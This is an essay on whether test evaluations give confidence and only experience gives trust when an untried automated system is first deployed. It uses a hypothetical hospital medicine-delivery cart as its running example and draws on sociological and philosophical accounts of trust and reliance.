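# Confidence and trust in deploying automated systems that have no track record

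## The decision to use a system for the first time

Before an automated system does any real work, someone has to decide to let it. The people who decide usually have results from the maker's tests, and may have results from an outside laboratory, but they have no record of how the system behaves in the job they want it to do. Engineers, doctors, military planners and regulators all face this problem. Some writers on the subject hold that tests can give people confidence in a system, but that trust has to come from experience.

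The manager of a hypothetical hospital must decide whether to adopt an automated cart that delivers medicines to patients. The hospital has never used such a machine. Pharmacy staff would load each patient's medicine into a drawer, the cart would drive itself to the ward and unlock the drawer at the patient's bed, and a nurse would hand over the medicine. In the maker's trials, the cart made 3,000 deliveries, none to the wrong patient.

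Hospitals already use robots to deliver medicines. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that carry infusions from the pharmacy to the wards of a hospital in Qingdao, China. Staff pack the infusions into compartments and enter the destination. The robot then takes the lift and passes through doors by itself, and only designated staff from the receiving ward can open their compartment. If the robot strays from its path or a lift breaks down, people carry the infusions instead. A systematic review, *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, covers an older cart called TUG, which pharmacy staff loaded and nurses unloaded. The cart carried most medicines, but not controlled drugs or those that a patient needed immediately.

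The manager can do more than approve or reject the cart. She could keep urgent drugs off it, or keep porters on call. She could also choose staged deployment, starting with limited use, such as on one ward, and expanding it as evidence from use accumulates.

### The working terms

The 3,000 deliveries are part of the cart's evaluation, meaning the tests, trials, simulations and analysis that people carry out before putting a system to real use. What an evaluation can reveal depends on the choices of the person who designs it. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, for example, participants played the parts of nurse and care recipient while a robot brought items and drinks to their rooms. In some deliveries, the person playing the care recipient varied the handover in ways the researchers had chosen beforehand. A trial like that can include awkward situations that are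 rare on a real ward, and it can leave out everyday ones if nobody thought of them.

A track record is the recorded successes and failures of a system in real use. An automated cart that has delivered medicine only in trials has no track record, however many deliveries it made, because no patient was waiting for the medicine. A track record leaves out any mistakes that nobody noticed.

Operating conditions are the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. For the cart, they might include a crowded corridor at the change of shift, two patients with the same surname, and a patient who moved to another bed after the pharmacy had loaded the drawers. A ward that moves several patients a day therefore has different operating conditions from a ward that moves one a month.

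Conditions can differ widely within a single hospital. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital where an autonomous delivery robot served several kinds of unit. The post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted the robot into their work. In the medical units, traffic and clutter got in the robot's way, staff had little tolerance for interruptions, and people resisted it. Anyone who had seen the robot only in the post-partum units would have expected it to do better elsewhere than it did.

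Failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one use drawn from its operating conditions. For the cart, it is the chance that a delivery picked at random from all those this hospital will request reaches the wrong patient. This probability depends on the hospital as well as the cart, so it may change if the cart moves to a busier ward. It also covers only deliveries to the wrong patient, and a cart that always reaches the right patient may still arrive late or block a fire door. Nobody knows the cart's failure probability at this hospital. The 3,000 failure-free trials provide some evidence, but working out how much they prove requires statistics and a comparison of the trials with the wards.

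Confidence is how probable someone thinks it is that a system will do a stated task well enough, whatever evidence they base that on. If the manager reads the trial results and concludes that a wrong delivery is very unlikely, she has confidence in the cart at that task. Confidence comes in degrees, and she may be very confident that the cart will find the right bed but much less confident that it will arrive on time. Confidence also requires no personal stake, so an engineer in another country who will never take medicine from the cart can have as much confidence in it as she does.

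Reliance means acting on the assumption that a person or thing will perform, whatever one's attitude towards it. A nurse who plans his morning around the cart's arrival relies on it. He may do so because he thinks well of it, or because the hospital has ended the old medicine round and he has no other way to get the drugs. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) distinguishes reliance from trust and allows for "reliance without trust".

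Trust is readiness to depend on someone or something where failure would do harm, without checking each action. Suppose the nurse compares the label on every packet with the patient's wristband. He relies on the cart to bring packets, but he does not trust it to bring the right ones. If he becomes ready to hand over the medicine without comparing, he trusts it. (Whether he ought to is another matter, and most hospitals would tell him to go on comparing.)

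Research on AI supports both parts of this definition. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supports the need for possible harm, arguing that trust is at issue only when the user takes a risk. On that view, an accuracy test can provide evidence that a system deserves trust, but it does not measure anybody's trust. The part about checking has the advantage of being countable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust among AI agents, programs that act with some independence, by how much each agent reduced its costly checks of a teammate with a reliable track record. The more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than versions of the same models that had no memory. An observer on the ward could similarly count how many labels the nurse still reads.

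Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trust in a person or system well placed. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, gives three conditions for a trustworthy system: it dependably does its job well, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The third condition is easy to forget. An automated hospital cart might stop at the right bed every time and still have drawers so confusing that tired nurses reach into the wrong one.

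A system can have these qualities before anyone can know that it does. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Similarly, the cart may already be good enough for the manager's wards, but she has to decide whether to use it without being able to look that up.

Neither confidence nor trust is defined here by its source. Confidence can grow from months of use as well as from trials, and trust is a readiness to stop checking, whatever produces it. If trust were defined as whatever experience produces, the thesis that only experience produces trust would be true by definition, and the hospital would learn nothing from it.

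### Who decides and who bears the risk

Asking whether "people" trust the cart ignores that those people know different things and have different things to lose. Tate makes this criticism about trust in autonomous systems generally: a vendor wants to know that a product will be profitable and its legal liability acceptable, a buyer that it is safe and worth the price, and a regulator that it follows the rules.

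In the hospital example, the maker knows the cart's design best and wants to sell it. The tester, who chooses the trials and decides what counts as a failure, works for the maker, so the manager may reasonably wonder whether an outsider would have looked harder for problems. The manager decides on behalf of others and will answer for the decision, but she will probably never use the cart herself.

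The nurse has to work with whatever system the manager chooses, and it may help or burden him in ways that don't appear in her budget. He is also the person best placed to catch its mistakes. Nurses who worked with the TUG cart thought it was reliable but disliked having to sort and store medicines, which technicians had previously done. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, a study of a ward robot whose tasks included delivering medicine, some nurses said that unreliability would deter them from working with it. They also worried that frail patients might drop or spill medicine while taking it out of the robot, a problem that a count of deliveries to the wrong patient would not include.

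The patient bears the risk. He has probably not seen the trial results, may not know that anyone had to decide whether to use the system, and will be in hospital for only a few deliveries.

These differences complicate any appeal to experience. After some months of service, the nurse will have watched a great many deliveries and the patient a few, while the manager will have a file of incident reports. That file is a track record, but like the trial results, it consists of figures that other people collected. If a good track record is enough for trust, the manager can come to trust the system from the file alone, but if trust requires first-hand experience, she may never acquire it, though the nurse will. Writers who say that trust comes from experience do not always make clear whether they mean first-hand experience or a track record.

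### The thesis and its two questions

The thesis examined here is that evaluation yields confidence, and only experience yields trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) make a fairly similar claim in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of how people use advice from AI in national security. They suggest that confidence in an AI system may come from faith in the programmers, the testers and the evaluation process, or from outside data about the system's reliability, while shared experience and familiarity generate trust. They do not rule out other sources of trust, so the "only" in the thesis goes further than they do. They also expect that experience can lower trust as well as raise it, because people who know a system well know its limitations.

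Tate argues for something close to the thesis, but on different grounds. He denies that any important kind of trust can be "built in" through design choices and testing, and says that each kind needs further deliberate action. For the people who operate a system, this includes training and familiarisation, but the authorities who permit its use need enough justified confidence to authorise it in specified contexts. In the hospital, the manager and the nurse would therefore have different requirements, and evaluation might be able to meet the manager's.

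Practitioners also disagree about what trust should be based on. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, sorted their views into four approaches. In one, trust is based on measuring outcomes and feeding the results back. This works well where feedback is quick, but its weakness is that the system affects people before anyone finds out how well it performed.

Buyers of AI systems, at least, mostly cannot get evidence from use easily, which makes the thesis matter more. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), AI systems are checked almost entirely before release, and there are few mechanisms for observing them afterwards. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a paper on AI agents in health care, cites a count by Meimandi and colleagues in which 83% of evaluations focused on technical correctness and only 5% covered behaviour over time.

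The thesis that trust comes only from experience also raises a problem, because the hospital can get experience of the cart only by using it. If it should not use the cart before trusting it, it can never start. Anyone who accepts the thesis must therefore either allow the first delivery with something less than trust or give up on new machines.

The thesis conflates a question about concepts with a question about justification. The conceptual question is whether confidence and trust are different things. Trust may be only a high degree of confidence in a case where harm is possible, or a person may be nearly certain that the cart will perform and still not be ready to depend on it unchecked. The question about justification is whether the hospital may start using the cart on the basis of test results alone.

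Whether confidence differs from trust is a separate question from what the manager needs before using the machine. Someone could think the two attitudes are quite different and that the manager needs only confidence. It is also possible to think they are the same attitude under two names and still consider 3,000 trials far too few for a machine that handles dangerous drugs.

The word "yields" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "causes" or "justifies". A week without mistakes may cause the nurse to stop reading labels, but that does not make the week good evidence, and it may be much weaker evidence than the trials were. Calibration is researchers' term for how closely people's trust in a system matches its performance, and experience can improve or worsen it. Psychologists can learn what causes trust by observing people, but whether the hospital may proceed depends on what the evidence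 supports and how much harm a mistake would do.

The meanings of "trust" and "confidence" vary from one author to the next. Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, a paper for the Canadian defence department, observes that writers often use them interchangeably, and Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence* reports the same habit in health care. Those who do separate them disagree about how. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes them by whether a person has considered the alternatives. Seligman (2001), in *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, nearly reverses Luhmann's thesis, arguing that familiarity gives confidence and that people need trust with strangers. Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, reviewed studies of public attitudes to risk analysis and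 found no consistent definition of either word.

"Confidence" also has technical senses. It can mean the score that a system attaches to its own prediction, as in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), or a person's sense of security about their own decision, as in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023). In statistics, a confidence level is a figure, such as 95%, attached to a bound on something like the failure probability. When an author writes that testing builds trust, or that it builds only confidence, readers need to know which meaning is intended before counting the sentence for or against the thesis.

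## How different authors separate confidence from trust

According to Adams, the distinction between confidence and trust that writers cite most often is one the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann published in 1988. Luhmann separates the two by whether a person sees a possible disappointment as the result of their own choice, not by how likely failure is or what evidence anyone has.

### Having a choice

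Niklas Luhmann's examples of confidence are expecting that politicians will try to avoid war and that a car will not suddenly leave the street and hit someone out for a Sunday walk. Nobody can live without such expectations. People mostly ignore the chance of disappointment, partly because it is small and partly because they would not know what else to do. His examples of trust are buying a used car, which may turn out to be a "lemon", and leaving a babysitter alone in the flat. The buyer and the parents could have chosen not to, but then they would have had no car or no evening out.

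The two attitudes lead to different reactions when things go wrong. If a car hits the walker, he will blame the driver or the car. The buyer of a lemon may blame the seller, but will also regret the purchase. Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise the person is just calculating and would go ahead anyway.

The same object can call for either confidence or trust. Anyone who takes part in an economy has to have confidence in money, but saving it or investing it in one way rather than another takes trust. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust ("at least if your party wins"), which turns back into confidence when voters decide that voting makes no difference. A visit to the doctor can involve either, depending on whether the patient thinks of it as a decision.

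In the hospital example, the manager could refuse the cart, so she trusts it in Luhmann's sense if she accepts it knowing that a wrong delivery might do more harm than the cart does good. A patient who takes whatever arrives at the bedside, and never considers refusing, has only confidence. Both classifications hold whether the evidence came from trials or from the wards, so Luhmann's distinction does not support the idea that evaluation yields only confidence. A first deployment is a rather clear case of trust as he defines it, because the manager knowingly takes the risk without a track record to go on.

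Other sociologists doubt that people who trust are weighing risks at all. Frederiksen (2014), in *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, interviewed 19 people in Denmark about their friends, relatives and colleagues. He asked them to compare these relationships instead of justifying their trust, because people who have to give reasons usually find some. One man, Carl, kept money out of his friendships because he had been bad at repaying friends himself. Frederiksen interprets such behavior as excluding the matters in which people would have to watch for regrets, so that they can trust in the remaining matters without assessing anything. Barbalet, in *A Characterization of Trust, and Its Consequences*, similarly defines trust as accepting dependency without information about the other's reliability. The handbook chapter *Risk and Trust* (2012) separates philosophical theories that treat trust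 as a kind of risk assessment from those that treat it as an alternative to risk assessment.

If trust is an alternative to assessment, the thesis fails, because a long track record is information about reliability. On Barbalet's definition, it would leave less room for trust than the hospital had on the first day. But Frederiksen limited his study to trust between people because he expected trust in systems and institutions to be a markedly different experience, so his interviews are weak evidence about carts.

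### Past performance and shared values

Researchers who study public attitudes to hazards separate confidence from trust differently. In *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), Michael Siegrist, Timothy Earle and Heinz Gutscher proposed that either confidence or trust can lead people to cooperate with those who manage a risk. In their model, which became known as the trust, confidence and cooperation model, confidence is based on performance and trust on similar values, though the two sometimes interact. The hazard in that paper was electromagnetic fields.

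Siegrist later illustrated the difference with household machines. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* (Hurst and Sintov, 2022) quotes a review in which he observes that a washing machine or a car may not work as expected but will not deceive anyone, because it has no intention to do so. The paper adopts a definition in which confidence rests on "past experiences or evidence" that future events will go as expected. That covers both the maker's 3,000 trials and the nurse's months with the cart. To have trust in this sense, the manager would need to judge that the people behind the cart want what she wants, for example that the maker would rather halt deliveries than hide a fault.

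Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle (2005), in *Perception of risk*, also treated trust and confidence as personality traits. They defined general trust as the belief that other people can be relied on, and general confidence as the conviction that everything is under control and uncertainty is low, so here too trust is about people and confidence is about how events will go.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested whether the two routes work separately. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as hang-gliding and mining. For each activity, the students received advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser was consistently more accurate, with figures that had a standard deviation of 5% around the true value, compared with 20% for the other. For 16 activities,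 the students saw the true figure after each estimate, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate. They also read that each adviser had answered five questions about values, such as whether money matters more than most things, either exactly as they had or in exactly the opposite way.

The students then judged 16 more activities without feedback. They leaned towards the adviser who had been more accurate and, separately, towards the one who shared their values, with no significant interaction between the two effects. On a scale where 0.5 meant equal trust in both advisers, the more accurate one scored about 0.6 based on how far the students followed the advice, and about 0.56 based on their own ratings of trust.

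These results support the claim that there are two routes. They give less support to the model's vocabulary, because a good record raised the students' ratings of how much they "trusted" an adviser, and under the model's definitions that would be confidence. Siegrist himself published a note in 2010 titled *Trust and Confidence: The Difficulties in Distinguishing the Two Concepts in Research*.

Hurst and Sintov applied the model to self-driving vehicles but disagreed with it on one point. They thought people might attribute integrity, meaning good intentions and shared values, to the vehicle itself as well as to its manufacturer. Across their four studies, with 3,937 participants in total, perceived integrity of the technology predicted people's intention to use such vehicles. Messages that raised perceived integrity also raised this intention and support for favourable policies. What the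 model calls trust can therefore grow when people read a message, even if they have not ridden in the vehicle or seen test results. However, people reported their intentions in online surveys, and they may act differently once driverless cars are available.

*Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* lists familiarity and the moral importance people attach to the matter as the two most important conditions that affect how trust relates to perceived risk. Familiarity is not the source of trust in the model.

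### A single prediction or a general disposition

Adams starts from laboratory research in which participants rate their confidence. A participant might decide whether two lines are parallel, then state how sure she is of her answer on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means a guess. Adams concludes that a confidence judgement concerns one event and rests mainly on how often such events have happened before. A trust judgement is broader, because the person considers a whole pattern of behaviour, asks why it occurred, and forms a view of what the other party is like, which may go well beyond the evidence. A person makes a trust judgement only when she has something to lose.

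Adams uses punctuality as an example. Someone asked whether a particular person will arrive on time for a meeting can give a probability based on that person's past arrivals, which Adams counts as confidence. Someone waiting for a friend, with a pleasant evening depending on it, will also ask whether the friend is the kind of person who is always late, and Adams counts this as trust. But the example changes two things at once, since the friend is both better known and more important to the person waiting. Comparing two people who know the friend equally well, only one of whom would lose an evening, would be more informative. They might well give the same probability that the friend will be late and differ only in how ready they are to depend on that estimate.

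Adams builds on a 1994 remark by Muir, a researcher on trust in automation, that confidence is "a qualifier which is associated with a particular prediction" and not a synonym for trust. A nurse who predicts that the cart will be late may have high confidence in his prediction but a low opinion of the cart. Adams complains that Muir does not explain how else confidence and trust differ. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reproduces Muir's definition of trust in automation. That definition includes an expectation of technically competent performance, which Siegrist and his colleagues would classify as confidence.

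Adams also discusses Shaw, who held that confidence comes from reason and fact while trust comes partly from faith. Adams disagrees. In her view, trust begins as soon as people observe behaviour, with little interpretation, so it can rest on facts too. It differs from confidence because people go on to infer more than they saw. She warns that even "the algebraic combination of many different confidence judgements" does not amount to a trust judgement.

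By this standard, the cart's 3,000 trials give the manager confidence, and 30,000 deliveries on the wards would do the same if she learned only an error rate from them. She would trust the cart once she had formed a view of how it generally behaves, including in situations that neither the trials nor the deliveries covered. Months of use on the wards might help her form that view, as might a week of watching engineers try to confuse the cart.

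Adams also suggests that one serious betrayal can turn trust into distrust, whereas the laboratory notion of confidence counts pieces of information without regard to their importance. The published text still has a comment in capitals after this sentence, from somebody who was not sure they agreed. The doubt seems fair, at least for confidence outside the laboratory, because a single delivery of the wrong drug would lower most people's estimate of the cart's reliability far more than one success would raise it, since failures are rare and therefore more informative.

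### Where the accounts conflict

| Author and term | Evidence | Object | Role of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhmann: confidence | No particular kind | Politicians, passing cars, money | Danger exists, but the person has not chosen it |
| Luhmann: trust | No particular kind | A used car, a babysitter | Essential: the person chooses it and may lose more than they gain |
| Siegrist and colleagues: confidence | Past performance | People, organisations or things | Does not separate the terms |
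| Siegrist and colleagues: trust | Similar values and intentions | People and institutions | Does not separate the terms |
| Adams: confidence | Base rates and earlier outcomes | One event or task | Not needed |
| Adams: trust | Past and present behaviour, feelings, motives | A general disposition | Essential |

The accounts differ most on the role of experience. In the trust, confidence and cooperation model, experience leads to confidence, which reverses the thesis that only experience yields trust. If the cart performs well for a year, the nurse gains confidence in it, but any trust he has comes from his opinion of the people responsible, which he could have formed before the cart arrived. Adams comes close to the same conclusion for cases where someone receives the experience as a list of outcomes. Luhmann's definitions do not mention experience.

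So none of the three accounts makes the thesis true by definition. Anyone who cites them together to support it is probably relying on their shared use of the words "confidence" and "trust".

### The words applied to automation

Horowitz and Kahn cite Luhmann when they separate trust from confidence in AI, and they keep his idea that trust is an active choice. But they also link trust to shared experience and say that confidence comes from laws, social norms and established benchmarks, and neither idea is part of his definition. For the link between trust and shared experience, they cite a 2019 article by Seligman and Montgomery. Seligman's earlier work connected familiarity with confidence, so even his own writing doesn't consistently support that link.

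Their experiment does not really test the link either. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and were then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The experiment varied confidence by describing the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it, and measured trust by asking whether people found AI exciting, sinister, dangerous and so on. Those answers reflect attitudes to AI in general, which participants had not formed by working with the algorithm in the experiment.

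People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, by about 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm. The description made more difference to people whose general trust in AI was above the median than to those below it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that testing matters more once people have overcome a barrier of trust. If so, the order fits poorly with the thesis, because general trust in AI came first and helped people act on being told that this particular system had been tested.

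Adams's version reappears in work on a driverless ferry in the Norwegian city of Trondheim. In the example of confidence that Glomsrud and Bach (2023) give in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, a passenger relies on the ferry's past performance, expecting it to be on time today because it was on time yesterday. Their example of trust is the passenger's belief that the ferry will carry him across safely, when he knows that he could drown. He may base that belief on other passengers' reports, the safety measures he has heard about and his own feelings.

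Glomsrud and Bach nevertheless regard confidence as the most important ingredient of trusting correctly. They illustrate this with an imaginary commuter, Bob, who decides against taking the ferry because his old friend Alice felt unsafe on it. A new colleague, Carol, then tells him that it is safe. He does not believe her at first, but he learns that she helped develop the ferry, and she takes him through the evidence about its safety mechanisms. Bob decides to try it, and only afterwards has a reassuring crossing of his own.

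Bob is ready to board before he has any first-hand experience. Carol has been a passenger as well as a developer, so her testimony mixes evidence from design with evidence from use, but her technical explanation is what changes his mind. DNV employees made up the story, and their company provides assurance, which means gathering and communicating evidence that gives people grounds for "justified confidence". The story therefore shows that their view is coherent, but it can't show whether commuters behave like Bob.

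The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also took "justified confidence" as its goal in its final report of 2021. The word "justified" matters most, because a buyer can be confident simply because a salesman was persuasive. That confidence is justified only if the evidence would support it without the salesman.

Health Education England chose "confidence" over "trust" for a different reason. Its report on AI in health care treats trust as typically all or nothing, whereas confidence varies by degree. A clinician has to weigh each output against the patient's other information, and may rightly have little confidence in a particular result even when the system has proved trustworthy.

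That is useful advice for clinicians, but readiness to depend also comes in degrees. The nurse might check every label, one in ten, or only those on dangerous drugs. The manager's decision to let the cart make its first delivery, however, is all or nothing, and she has to make it with some intermediate degree of confidence, whether she calls it confidence or trust.

### Separating the evidence from the attitude

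The thesis pairs evidence from tests with an estimate, and evidence from use with a readiness to depend. But some people are ready to depend on a machine because of tests, and some who have a long record of its use go no further than an estimate, so neither kind of evidence produces only the attitude it is paired with.

The thesis predicts two of the combinations. The engineer abroad who has read the cart's trial results has an estimate based on tests but no occasion to depend on the cart. A nurse who stops reading the labels after a year without finding a mistake is ready to depend on the cart because of experience using it.

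The combination of tests and readiness to depend is harder to reconcile with the thesis. Suppose a passenger books a seat on the first commercial flight of a newly certified type of aircraft, knowing that it has never carried passengers. He could have taken an older type at the same hour and price, so he isn't boarding merely because he has to travel, and he sleeps through take-off. He cannot check anything the aircraft does, and a failure might kill him. By any ordinary standard he is ready to depend on the aircraft, and he also trusts it in Luhmann's sense, although it has no track record.

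An insurer is the opposite case. It has ample evidence from use, in the form of thirty years of claims for a kind of industrial press, so it can estimate quite precisely how many will injure someone next year and set a premium. It may lose money if the estimate is wrong, but it does not depend on the presses to work well. It could insure a dangerous press just as profitably at a higher price, even though the actuary who made the estimate might refuse to go near one.

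Even if the insurer's estimate is unfavourable, a good record would not always make people ready to depend on a system. The harm a failure would do and the effort a check takes affect their readiness, as well as the evidence. A nurse can have an excellent opinion of the cart after a year and still read every label, because one mistake with a dangerous drug would be terrible and reading takes two seconds. Her estimate may be higher than that of the colleague who has stopped checking.

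So a person can come to trust a system through evaluation, and can have experience with it yet still have only an estimate. Perhaps people usually need experience before they stop checking, or should have it, but definitions of confidence and trust can't establish either claim.

Defenders of the thesis that trust comes from experience have a good reply to the case of the aircraft. The passenger has never flown on this type, but he and nearly everyone he knows have flown on others that passed similar tests. He sleeps through take-off because certification has a track record. If nobody had ever compared the results of such tests with what happened later in service, a sensible person would stay awake or refuse to fly. On this view, the passenger's trust still comes from experience with the testers and with earlier aircraft, and he extends it to the new one because of its test results.

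Luhmann partly supports the reply. He defines trust without reference to experience, but writes that its development "depends on local milieu and personal experience", and that people need a fairly concrete setting in which to test it. He then allows that television can extend these conditions, for instance to political leaders whom viewers have never met, so the experience need not be strictly first-hand.

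The reply is right about the passenger, I think most readers would agree, but it gives up the original thesis.

The hospital manager could now have grounds for trust before the first delivery if the maker had tested two earlier carts in the same way and their error rates on the wards were close to those in the trials. She would then have the relevant kind of experience, though none with this cart.

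If the maker had never built a cart before, she would have no earlier carts by which to judge the same 3,000 trials. That would weaken her estimate as much as her readiness to depend on the cart, because she would not know how well results from such trials predict performance on real wards. Experience with earlier machines and their testers supports both confidence and trust, so it cannot be what distinguishes them.

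## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A nurse who stops reading the labels trusts the cart in the sense that he is ready to depend on it without checking. Many philosophers would say he only relies on it, because they see trust as an attitude towards someone who can mean well or badly, or who can keep or break a promise, and a cart can do neither. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, a paper on AI, calls this richer attitude moral trust, which involves evaluating the other party as a moral agent, or as responsible, accountable or rational.

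If these philosophers are right, placing moral trust in the cart will always be a mistake, whether the evidence comes from trials or from years of use on the wards. The thesis that only experience yields trust would then have to be about some other attitude, or about trust in people.

### A stopped clock and an absent colleague

Suppose the nurse is late for work because his alarm clock stopped. A month later he is late again because a colleague who had promised him a lift did not turn up. He loses an hour's pay both times. He may swear at the clock and replace it, but he will want the colleague to explain herself, and if she couldn't be bothered to come, he will think she has wronged him.

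The philosopher Annette Baier made this difference in reaction central to trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. So people can rely on a person just as they rely on a clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about alarm clocks, which can disappoint their owners when they break but cannot betray them.

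On Baier's account, the neighbours did not trust Kant because they did not rely on his goodwill towards them. She describes a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, and they may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away, but they no longer trust the people around them. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, but they trust him only if they also depend on his wanting to keep them safe.

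Later philosophers mostly kept the contrast but disagreed about what turns reliance into trust. Richard Holton focused on the attitude of the person who trusts. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* summarises his 1994 view of trust as reliance from a participant stance, the stance people take towards those they hold answerable and are ready to feel grateful to or betrayed by. The nurse takes that stance towards his colleague but not towards his clock. Holton's example is a drama class in which people let themselves fall and the group catches them. He thinks a person can decide to trust the group without first believing that it will catch her.

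Karen Jones (1996) stayed closer to Baier. She defines trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, plus an expectation that the person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them. The clock can't meet that expectation, since it rings at six whether or not anyone is in the room, whereas the colleague gets out of bed partly because she knows the nurse is waiting.

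Russell Hardin (2002) has a less warm-hearted account of trust, which he calls encapsulated interest. The nurse trusts his colleague if he thinks it is in her interest to look after his interests. She may be fond of him, want the relationship to continue because it is useful to her, or want to protect her reputation. If she comes only to protect her reputation, Hardin would still say that the nurse trusts her, while Baier would say that he merely relies on her.

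Katherine Hawley (2014) dropped the requirement about motives. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. An example in Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* shows why commitment might matter. A man arrives at work without his keys, expecting a colleague to let him in because she always comes early. If she is late that morning, he can't feel betrayed, because he had only predicted that she would be there. He could feel betrayed if she had promised to be there, even though her goodwill may be the same in both cases.

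Hawley's account also covers distrust. If the nurse stops relying on a clock that loses ten minutes a night, he doesn't distrust it in Hawley's sense, because the clock never had a commitment to keep. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a paper that criticises her account and proposes a repair, gives the example of a bookshelf, which people rely on but don't trust.

### The argument against trusting machines

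These accounts supply an argument that fits in three lines:

- To trust someone is to depend on their motives or commitments, and not just on their regular behaviour.
- A machine has no motives and no commitments.
- People can therefore rely on a machine, but they cannot trust it.

The argument doesn't require settling which account is best. Resenting a clock is silly because it has no goodwill or interests, can't be moved by the thought that someone needs it, and can't make a promise.

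Ullmann-Margalit (2001), in *Trust, Distrust, and In Between*, developed an account in which trust is personal. In a passage from the later published version, which Adams quotes, she says that reliance and confidence need not involve attributing intentions to anyone, and so lend themselves more readily to probabilities. A person may rely on a bridge, but "Trust, in contrast, relates only to people." (Adams replies that it makes sense to speak of trust in automation when the attitude goes beyond simple probabilities.)

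*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to a European Commission expert group that had asked for AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan divides trust into five components: confidence that the other party will act, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motives. He grants that AI can meet the first three. A passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and is vulnerable to it. But the car cannot betray him. It has no feelings towards him, so it has no goodwill, and it cannot bear responsibility for breaking a commitment.

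Ryan also discusses what he calls the rational account of trust, on which trusting someone is just predicting that they will perform. AI can satisfy that, but Ryan says the account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour from his record, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which seems wrong.

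The example is persuasive, but it may not show quite what Ryan wants it to. The staff expect good treatment only while the sanctions last and would watch the employer closely if the law changed, so their wariness could come from a prediction about other circumstances. Motives matter to that prediction because they help people judge what someone will do in a new situation. If the colleague's car won't start, and she cares about the nurse or takes her promise seriously, she will phone him or send a taxi, whereas nothing about the clock makes up for a flat battery.

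When evidence about a machine is missing, its users can't count on its goodwill instead, as they might with a new colleague. If two patients with the same surname swap beds, users have to base their expectations of the cart on its design, on tests or on earlier cases. This practical difference between the cart and a colleague remains whether people say they trust the cart or only rely on it.

### Where the argument is weakest

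Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, so people can trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a swindler. If the nurse believes that the cart cares about his patients, he is mistaken, but he may still have moral trust in it. Ryan allows for this and calls it misplaced trust. The argument therefore supports the claim that moral trust in machines is always a mistake, but it doesn't show that such trust never occurs.

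A story by Herman Tavani, which Ryan discusses, shows how someone might mistake reliance on a machine for trust. Tavani imagines a future in which his wife urgently needs to get to a hospital, but their car's robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani says he felt let down by Johnny-Bot. Baier associates that reaction with trust, but Ryan counts this case as disappointment because the robot could not freely have done otherwise. Tavani himself concedes that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal. Ryan's test therefore works only if it concerns the reactions that would be fair, because people's actual reactions to machines are not reliable evidence of what the machines are.

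The claim that machines have no motives is safe for the clock and the cart, but how far it applies to other machines depends on which account of trust is right. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and accepts that engineers may program AI with motivational states, but he objects that it feels nothing. That matters on Jones's account, but Hawley's requires a commitment and Hardin's requires an interest, and neither obviously requires a feeling. An AI agent whose output includes a promise to finish a task by noon looks rather more like the absent colleague than the clock does. Ryan could still answer that only people and organisations can be held responsible if the agent doesn't finish.

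Critics have also disputed the claim that trust must depend on a motive or a commitment. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) argues that trust can't always be the moral relationship Baier describes, because people also trust cars, dirt paths and search engines. Faulkner can reply that this is trust only in what he calls the predictive sense, which means relying on something and believing that things will turn out well. Someone who trusts a car to start or ice to hold in this sense can be disappointed but not betrayed.

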